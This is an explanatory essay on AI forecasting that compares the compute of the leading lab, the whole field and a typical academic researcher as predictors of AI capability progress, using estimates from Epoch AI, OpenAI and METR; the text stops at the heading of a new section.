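# Does the compute of the best-resourced lab or compute across the field better predict AI progress?

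## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by running the network over large amounts of data and correcting it a little at a time, a process called training. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers call the computing power behind it compute, and they measure it either as the number of operations performed (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or as the capacity of the hardware. For more than a decade, developers have tended to get better models by using more compute, and compute is much easier to count than good ideas. So people who forecast AI progress often start by extending the past trend in compute.

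A forecaster who uses compute to predict AI progress has to choose whether to track the best-resourced lab's compute, the total across the field, or the compute available to an ordinary capable researcher. These quantities can grow at very different rates, and tracking a fast-growing one is of little use if progress depends on another.

### A chart and a footnote

Much of this discussion draws on a chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The chart ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling about every 3.4 months. (OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (AI Impacts, 2018) quoted that figure a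 day later.) If compute had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it would have grown only 7-fold.

OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, which trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, the chip-time method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and direct counting gives 0.0054. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI aimed to be right only within a factor of two or three, but an error of that size hardly matters when the two systems differ by a factor of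 about 300,000.

For the chart, OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. The chart therefore records the biggest efforts and doesn't show how much compute the rest of the field was using.

OpenAI chose this measure because it held that the compute used to train a single model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are, more so than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre. Limits on how many chips can usefully work on the same training run prevent a developer from putting all available hardware into one model. Much of the growth came from loosening those limits. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results on the chart used between one and eight chips, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. After that, new techniques let developers spread a run across many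 more chips, and developers were willing to pay for the larger runs. The largest run could therefore grow quickly even while the world's stock of chips grew slowly. Most neural-network compute at the time also went to running finished models, not training new ones.

According to *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before that.

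The objection that concerns us came earlier, in the last footnote of Garfinkel's (2018) *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasting. Garfinkel mainly argued that if compute had grown faster than people thought, they must have been overestimating the returns on it. But he noted in the footnote that OpenAI's data describe only the best-resourced projects. The data are clearly relevant if progress depends mainly on how far the team with the fewest limits on its compute can get, but they imply relatively little if the typical compute of talented researchers matters most, or if the compute of various groups isn't very informative. Garfinkel did not say which of these views he held.

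The positions differ over what holds progress back. On the leader view, some results appear only in a very large run, however many small ones are done. (OpenAI's reason for counting compute per model is close to this.) On the typical-compute view, good ideas are scarce and can come from many people, but researchers can only discover what they have the compute to test. A sceptic about all such figures can point out that OpenAI's own list of what drives AI included algorithmic innovation and data as well as compute. OpenAI picked out compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", which justifies measuring it but gives little reason to think it is the bottleneck.

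One reader of the footnote also worried that researchers with a lot of compute and researchers with little might stop learning from each other. The reader cited a lip-reading system that had far surpassed earlier ones, thanks to large-scale infrastructure and some clever algorithmic tricks. A machine-learning conference rejected the paper, and a reviewer praised the engineering but found it hard to see how others could build on it. If such cases became common, progress might slow even as the leader's compute kept growing. Neither the leader view nor the typical-compute view accounts for this, since each follows one group and ignores what the groups learn from each other.

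### The largest, the total and the median

Garfinkel's footnote does not mention the field's total compute. Even if the leader's compute is not all that matters, it does not follow that the field's total is what matters. That total is also easy to confuse with a typical researcher's share, but it can grow while the typical share shrinks.

Suppose a field has one lab with 100 units of compute, four labs with 20 units each, and 100 small groups with 0.2 units each. The largest holding is 100 units, the total (aggregate compute) is 200, and the median group has 0.2. Now suppose different parts of this field quadruple their compute.

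| Who quadruples | Largest | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 4× | 2.5× | no change |
| Only the four middle labs | no change | 2.2× | no change |
| Only the 100 small groups | no change | 1.3× | 4× |
| Everyone | 4× | 4× | 4× |

When only the leading lab's compute grows, the field's total still rises a good deal, while the typical group's compute stays the same. A forecaster who switches from the leader's compute to the field's total may therefore still be measuring mostly the same growth. When every group's compute grows by the same factor, all three measures rise by that factor, so data from such a period could not show which of them was driving progress.

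How closely total compute follows the leader's compute depends on the leader's share. If a lab with share *s* of the total multiplies its compute by *g* and nobody else changes theirs, the total grows by a factor of 1 + *s*(*g* − 1). The biggest lab's share is one half in the toy field but more like a tenth in the real one, where quadrupling that lab's compute would raise the total only 1.3-fold.

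The total is a sensible thing to track only if compute in different hands adds up, and whether it does depends on how big an experiment has to be before it is informative. Suppose that testing a new idea takes 0.1 units. The small groups can then run 200 tests at once between them, the leader can run 1,000, and adding the two makes sense. If a test takes 5 units, the small groups can run none at all, although their 20 units are still in the total. If it takes 50, only the leader can test anything, and the largest holding is the only number worth knowing. (This treats ideas as interchangeable. A hundred separate groups will presumably think of more varied things to try than one lab will, which is a point in favour of the small groups at any scale where they can test something.)

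The median depends on whether one counts groups or researchers. Across the groups in the toy field, it is 0.2 units. But if the leader employs 500 researchers, the middle labs 200 each and the small groups five each, the median researcher works at a middle lab with 20 units, a hundred times as much. A definition of "typical compute" needs to specify whether it refers to people or groups, and which of them count as capable.

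### What a lab does with its compute

"The leader's compute" can mean either the largest single training run, which is what OpenAI charted, or all the chips the lab owns or rents. Analysts usually measure a lab's chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's total at around 20 million.

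A fleet's compute has several uses. Training compute goes into the final training of a particular model. Experiment compute goes into the rest of a lab's development work: small trial runs, tests of new methods, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Inference compute runs finished models, mostly to answer users.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which just under 10% went to the final training runs of released models. They found shares of about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

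Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its fleet of chips about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half that year, they accounted for roughly a twentieth of the cost of running the fleet. A lab can therefore double its largest run without new chips by using some that had been running experiments. It can also double its fleet to serve more users without training anything bigger. A forecaster who believes that the leader sets the pace would treat these two changes very differently.

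### Better methods and effective compute

Models improve through better methods as well as more physical compute. Algorithmic progress means improvement that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that much of this improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, so the name is a little misleading.

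Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying physical compute by this gain gives effective compute:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × physical compute

If a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP using methods three times as efficient as an earlier baseline, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to that baseline. The baseline methods would have needed three times the hardware time to produce the same model.

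The formula is simplest when a method gives everyone the same gain, but some methods give larger gains at larger scales. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Such scale-dependent methods make it harder to separate the contribution of compute from that of ideas, because a lab that only adds chips will find its methods becoming more efficient relative to older ones even if it has invented nothing.

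### How to measure what models can do

AI progress here usually means frontier capability, the best performance any model has reached by a given date. Two measures of it are common.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Models released several years apart are hard to compare on a single benchmark, because scores approach full marks as models improve. Epoch AI uses the results of models tested on more than one benchmark to work out which benchmarks are harder, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. Epoch chose both anchor points for convenience, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, and GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable.

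The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than a person. Its success also varied among tasks of around that length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

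The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

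### Three things that people call progress

The ECI and the time horizon are good measures of "progress" when it means the first appearance of a capability anywhere. But people also use the word when an existing capability becomes cheaper or when somebody discovers a better method. The same compute figure may not predict all three.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate the first two with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. An actor invests *i* dollars. Hardware turns the money into a compute budget, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and methods turn the budget into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). As both functions improve over time, the investment needed for a fixed level of performance falls, which they call the access effect. The performance that a fixed investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect.

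Suppose a capability requires a certain level of performance. As methods and hardware improve, a large investor reaches that level first, then a middling company, then an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor has moved on to something better.

This result mostly follows from its assumptions, so it supports the leader view less than it appears to. Pilz and colleagues begin with actors who have equal access to better methods and differ only in how much they invest. If more investment always buys more performance, the largest investor has to be first. They do offer a real example in GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which showed abilities that nobody had seen in earlier models. They also mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and fits the leader view less well. It took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used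 for the language model GPT-3 in the same period. The leader view is therefore probably strongest for general-purpose models and weaker for specialised ones.

The cost of achieving an existing capability can fall sharply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Cheaper chips account for part of that drop, but better methods alone can greatly reduce the compute needed. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, matched the older program a year later with an eighth of the compute.

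Followers' compute matters directly for this kind of progress. In the toy field, if a new capability first takes all of the leader's 100 units, a middle lab with 20 units can reproduce it once the requirement has fallen fivefold, while a small group with 0.2 units has to wait for a 500-fold fall. If the requirement drops by a factor of three each year, the middle lab waits about a year and a half and the small group more than five and a half years. The small groups' wait gets shorter if their own compute grows, but a chart of the largest runs would not show that growth.

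The leader still matters here because followers can learn from its models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which someone must first pay to train. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

The leader view looks most doubtful, at first sight, on the discovery of methods. In an appendix to the 2018 analysis, OpenAI listed important results that needed very little compute. The paper that introduced the Transformer used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in the same year. Generative adversarial networks, a way to train image generators, took less than 0.006, about as much as AlexNet. The Adam optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a network's numbers during training, took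 less than 0.0007.

These figures are suggestive, but they cover only the published results, not any failed attempts that came before. Small runs can also come from large labs. The Transformer came from Google, which had far more compute than the paper used, whereas generative adversarial networks came from a university group in Montreal. Finding a scale-dependent method and benefiting from it may also take very different amounts of compute. Researchers comparing the Transformer with the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP would have seen a sixfold gain, but they would have needed thirty times as much compute to see it grow to 26-fold.

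## How much compute do the leader, the whole field and a typical researcher have?

The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, and the lab that probably has the most chips has increased its stock about fourfold. The world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly, and the compute an ordinary academic can afford grows more slowly still. Most figures in the table are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much compute AI developers have and use.

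| Quantity | Latest level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, 2025) | 4–5× a year |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (0.4 million in 2024, 0.1 million in 2023) | about 4× a year |
| World stock of AI chips | about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12–16 million were running | 2.6× in the newest yearly figure, about 3× in 2025 |
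| Typical academic researcher | about four GPUs (graphics chips, such as the H100) in 2024 | about 1.3× a year on a fixed budget |

Over five years, growth of 4× a year comes to about 1,000-fold, 2.6× a year to about 120-fold, and 1.3× a year to less than fourfold.

### The largest training runs

OpenAI's 2018 doubling time of 3.4 months equals more than 11-fold growth a year. Growth has been much slower over longer periods. Epoch AI's fitted trend for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 is about 4.1× a year. For models among the ten largest at their release, growth was 5.3× a year over the whole period but about 4.2× after 2018.

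The post-2018 figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3×, because the period then starts with two very high points. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates growth since 2020 at about 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

A few well-known models roughly fit growth of 4× to 5× a year. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4× a year from there would give 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5× would give 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies growth of about 4.3× a year since GPT-3.

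This series is weakest after early 2025, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models from then on. Somebody may well have done a larger training run than Grok 4's without publishing enough to estimate its compute.

### The best-resourced lab

OpenAI is the only leading lab to have disclosed the size of its computing fleet over several years, measured in electric power. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Electrical capacity roughly tripled each year, while computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt.

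Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power to chips. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million of them. A newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI has a mixture of chips, and Epoch AI assumed that those it added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation. This gave an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

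Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's fleet from its reported spending on cloud computing and the going price of chip time. This gave 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate. The two methods disagree more about the end of 2024, where spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000. OpenAI's fleet therefore grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power method and about 3.2-fold by the spending method, so "4× a year" is only approximate. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because turning a year's spending into a year-end fleet requires more guesses.

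OpenAI may not have been the leader. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI started with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumed that 69% were running, and allotted 46% of those to DeepMind. The 46% share is partly guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that business both rents chips to outsiders and runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies. The medians for the other large labs are 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for xAI.

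What a company can train or test depends more on the chips it uses than on the chips it owns. A ranking by ownership would look very different. Google would lead easily, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost nothing, because they rent nearly all of their compute. Five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

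The leader can also change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic's compute cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, a data series that tracks the leader's compute will have to switch to Anthropic, and it will then grow faster than OpenAI's own compute.

### The whole field

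Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have delivered. It relies on company revenue, prices and press reports because nobody can count the world's chips directly. Most of its uncertainty intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the median. It does not subtract chips no longer in service, but this makes little difference when most of the stock is less than two years old.

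A larger problem is that delivered chips may sit unused for months. Chip designers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

This is the main reason Epoch AI gave a range, 10% to 15%, when it estimated OpenAI's share of the world's running compute in May 2026. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11% of 16 million and 14% of 12 million. The estimate leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add a quarter to OpenAI's total. OpenAI can't easily turn those chips over to research, so there is a good case for leaving them out.

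Epoch AI also concluded that the five best-resourced labs together probably had less than half of the world's compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had perhaps 20% to 30% between them. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, but their AI labs seemed to use only around half of that. Epoch AI called these figures more tentative than its usual data work. Its later medians for the five labs, from September 2026, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. "Under half" is thus likely but not safe. (A longer installation delay would also lower the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs, which would bring the 51% down a little.)

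Much of the remaining compute has little to do with improving the best models. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Other chips run openly available language models, generate images and video, or serve cloud companies' customers. The world total is therefore a poor measure of the compute that goes into AI research. It could rise a lot because social networks wanted better recommendations, without giving researchers any more compute for experiments.

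The world total tripled in 2025, and the latest yearly growth figure, from November 2026, is 2.6×. Growth in quarterly additions has also slowed, from about 6× a year in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too, so its growth should settle at around 2.5× a year unless chip production speeds up.

### What a typical researcher can use

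*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no cloud computing budget. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the language researchers surveyed had access to fewer than eight GPUs, while 2.2% had access to 1,000 or more. Many of those surveyed could only adjust models that others had trained.

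Four GPUs can train some models that were originally trained on many more. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured how long it takes to train known models on university hardware. It also surveyed academics and is probably the source of the four-GPU figure. Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With well-chosen settings, four GPUs can train it in 18 days, using less than half the GPU-days.

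The four GPUs still provide far less compute than frontier training runs use. If they were H100s, which is a generous assumption, and ran for a whole year at 30% of their top speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^22 operations. That is an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 1/13,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

How much compute a typical researcher has depends on whether the term includes people at the big labs. OpenAI used about half of its fleet, or some 900,000 H100-equivalents, for research and development in 2025. If 2,000 people shared that evenly (both the number and the even split are made up), each would have 450, over a hundred times as much as the typical academic. In practice a few large projects use most of it, so the median person at a lab presumably has much less than the average.

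Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States for *Resource Democratization* and found that they worried more about talent and data than about compute. Academic and industry researchers gave mostly similar answers.

This is some evidence against the idea that typical compute sets the pace, but I would not call it strong evidence, 

because people choose projects to fit the hardware they have. Somebody with four GPUs who studies a four-GPU question may report no shortage at all. People with far more compute can feel very short of it. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the team behind Nvidia's own Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) that "we're all supply constrained" and that one of his main jobs was getting more chips for his researchers. How short of compute people feel is evidently a poor guide to how much they have.

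Whether researchers work at a university or a company is also only a rough guide to how much compute they have. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more compute tended to get more citations, but compute did not correlate strongly with whether the work came from a university or a company. However, the study covers only published work, and the biggest labs leave much of their work unpublished.

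The surveys covered different groups of people, so they can't show how fast typical compute is growing. A rough estimate can instead be based on how much compute a fixed budget buys. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a research group with flat funding can expect about 1.3× as much compute each year as the year before.

In 2026 even that was probably too optimistic. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30%, so a group renting on a fixed budget got almost a quarter less compute. Memory prices also rose sharply for groups that buy equipment. StoreHub (2026) estimated that fixed academic equipment budgets lost 40% to 60% of their purchasing power for high-memory systems.

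*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading public-sector systems grew 1.9× a year between 2019 and 2025, compared with 2.7× for the leading company systems. Companies' share of the total performance in its dataset rose from 40% to 80%. Use of public machines is also uneven. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national resources.

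If the leader's compute grows 4× a year, the ratio between it and the compute of a group on a fixed budget about triples every year. The ratio would still double each year if the group's compute grew as fast as that of the best public machines.

### Why the leader can't outgrow the world for ever

A lab's compute is its share of the world's compute multiplied by the world total. It follows that

leader's growth = world growth × growth of the leader's share

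This is true by definition. It is useful because the two factors on the right have different limits. World growth depends on how many chips the industry can make, while a share cannot exceed 100%.

Dean (2025) used this split in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, so the world's compute would grow about 2.25× a year. The leading company's share would grow by about 1.5× a year, from around 5% at the end of 2024 to around 20% at the end of 2027. Together, these would increase the leader's compute by about 3.4× a year (2.25 × 1.5), or 40-fold over three years. World growth alone would give roughly an 11-fold increase, and the leader's rising share accounts for the rest.

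The part of this forecast about compute share held up well in 2025. OpenAI's fleet grew 4× to 4.5× on the power-based estimates while the world stock tripled, so its share rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. World growth was faster than Dean expected, but the forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's 20 million because Dean had started from a higher estimate for 2024.

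How long can a share keep rising? Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the two leading labs together start with 20% of the world's compute. (It put the actual share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025.) Their compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 3×, so their combined share grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share would double to 40% in about two and a half years, pass 80% within five, and reach 100% after 5.6. Reaching 100% is impossible in practice, since other labs and industries want chips too. Before then, the labs' growth has to slow or the world's has to speed up until the two rates match.

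The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If the two labs could never get more than half of the world's compute, they would reach that limit in a little over three years. If the world's compute also grew 2.6× a year instead of 3×, they would reach it in about two. But a single lab that starts with 10% and has no rivals for the remaining chips could keep up its growth for eight years.

Once the leader's share of the world's compute stops rising, its compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For the leader to keep growing 4× a year, the whole industry would then have to quadruple its compute annually. Even with chips getting 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to triple every year. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Three more triplings would take that to about a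 quarter of today's output, which is hard to imagine unless AI makes the economy grow far faster. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25× a year after 2027, as manufacturers run short of capacity to make the silicon. Even with better chips, the world's compute would then grow only about 1.7× a year.

The size of the largest training run also depends on the fraction of the fleet that a lab gives to it. A lab whose fleet has stopped growing can still train larger models by raising that fraction, but not for long. If a final run takes about a twentieth of the fleet, as the rough figures for OpenAI suggest, then runs growing 5× a year would need the whole fleet in less than two years.

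### How Carey's estimate turned out

In 2018 Carey asked how long the trend in OpenAI's chart could last before it became too expensive. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. The compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey therefore calculated that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

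Carey then considered who might pay. A technology company could perhaps spend $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The US government could perhaps spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, which is about what the Manhattan Project cost at its peak. Companies would have to drop out after roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the government after five or six. If specialised chips cut the cost of compute by a further factor of 1,000, the trend could last another three or four years, which is how Carey arrived at an outer limit of ten. (There is a small slip in the conversion from compute to cost. The cost would have risen tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, so each limit should be somewhat less than a tenth shorter.)

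Carey presented these as upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner, but Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected it to continue for another five years. It stopped almost at once. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.5 months from there, the largest run would have reached about 7 × 10^25 FLOP by May 2020. GPT-3, which came out that month, took less than a two-hundredth of that. If the trend had lasted until companies reached Carey's spending limit in early 2022, the largest run would have taken about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the training compute of Grok 4, which came out more than three years later.

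A lack of money can't have stopped the early, rapid growth in training compute. By the estimate Dean uses, GPT-4 cost around $100 million to train, a two-hundredth of what Carey thought a company could afford. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it, until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large, purpose-built clusters. If so, the early growth was like growth from taking a rising share of the world's chips, which can be very fast while there is more hardware to take over but has to slow down afterwards.

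Carey's spending limits now look low. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, although that covers all its uses rather than one experiment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and argues that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading labs.

### The time it takes to build

Even a lab with enough money has to wait for its chips, and larger orders take longer. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result.

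A developer can rent up to about $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes around half a year, and building a data centre for $3 billion takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, a lab may also need a new power plant, which brings the wait to two or three years. At $300 billion, the world would need new chip factories, which would take four or five years.

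Such delays slow growth because investors prefer to fund one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. The longer each expansion takes, the longer they wait to fund another. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and its spending was growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI's best guess was around 2035.

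There are decent objections to this. Investors may not need to wait for a finished product if they can judge a model's value earlier. Builders can also work faster than usual. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though projects of that size typically take a year or two. Epoch AI acknowledges that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months.

The slowdown has not arrived so far. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 is about three times what it spent in 2025, well above the 2.2× that Epoch AI had extrapolated. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it more than tripled each year. But the longest waits in the estimate apply to investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which the labs are only now approaching.

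A lab can also avoid the wait by taking over chips that somebody else has already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. The deal raised Anthropic's share of the world's compute without adding to the total. As long as such chips are available, slow construction limits growth in the world's compute more than growth in the leader's.

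## What can past growth in frontier compute show?

Past growth shows that compute and AI capability rose together. It can't show whose compute mattered, because the best-resourced lab's compute, the world's total and the amount a fixed budget buys have all grown roughly exponentially. Each is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and so is the best ECI score on an ordinary scale since late 2024. The score therefore correlates strongly with all three measures and with the date.

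### One trend, three explanations

The best score on the ECI has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the compute that matters adds a fixed number of points. Then

points per year = points per tenfold × log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

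The estimated gain from each tenfold increase in compute depends on the growth rate used. If the leading lab's compute determines the pace of progress, the relevant rate is that of OpenAI's fleet, about 4× a year. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.60, so a gain of 14 points a year implies 14 / 0.60, or about 23 points for each tenfold increase.

| Compute that drives progress | Growth a year | Implied gain per tenfold |
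|---|---|---|
| Leader's whole fleet | 4× | 23 points |
| World total | 3× | 29 points |
| What a fixed budget buys | 1.3× | 123 points |

If growth continues at these rates, all three views imply that ECI will rise another 14 points next year. Extending the ECI trend in a straight line, without considering compute, gives the same forecast.

The calculation attributes all progress to compute, although methods also improved over the same period, so the implied gains don't estimate what more chips alone would achieve. The 123 points for typical compute also look suspiciously high, since only 66 points separate LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023, from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. A defender of the typical-compute view could reply that the figure describes a world nobody has observed, in which every capable researcher can run experiments ten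 times as large, rather than one developer with ten times the chips. That is a fair reply, but the view then depends on a very large effect that nobody has measured.

The forecasts separate once the growth rates change. The next table keeps the implied gains from the first one and varies the growth rates.

| Scenario | Leader view | Aggregate view | Typical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 4×, world 3×, fixed budget 1.3× | 14 points a year | 14 | 14 |
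| Leader slows to 3× | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| World slows to 2.6×, leader stays at 4× | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Leader and world both slow to 1.7× | 5 | 7 | 14 |

In the second row, the leader's share of the world's compute has stopped rising. The last row uses Dean's assumptions for the years after 2027. In that row, the leader and aggregate views nearly match again, and the main difference is between them and the typical view.

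Even when the forecasts differ, it may take a while to tell which is right. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of about 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. If the leader's growth fell to 3× and the leader view were correct, the best score would be about 3 points below trend after a year, still within that interval.

Steady growth also hides delays. A lab may need a year or more to turn new chips into a better model, so this year's ECI might be better compared with last year's compute. But if compute quadruples every year, last year's figure is always a quarter of this year's, so using it doesn't change the slope of the line. A delay of one year, three years or none fits the data equally well.

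### The same problem with aeroplanes and solar panels

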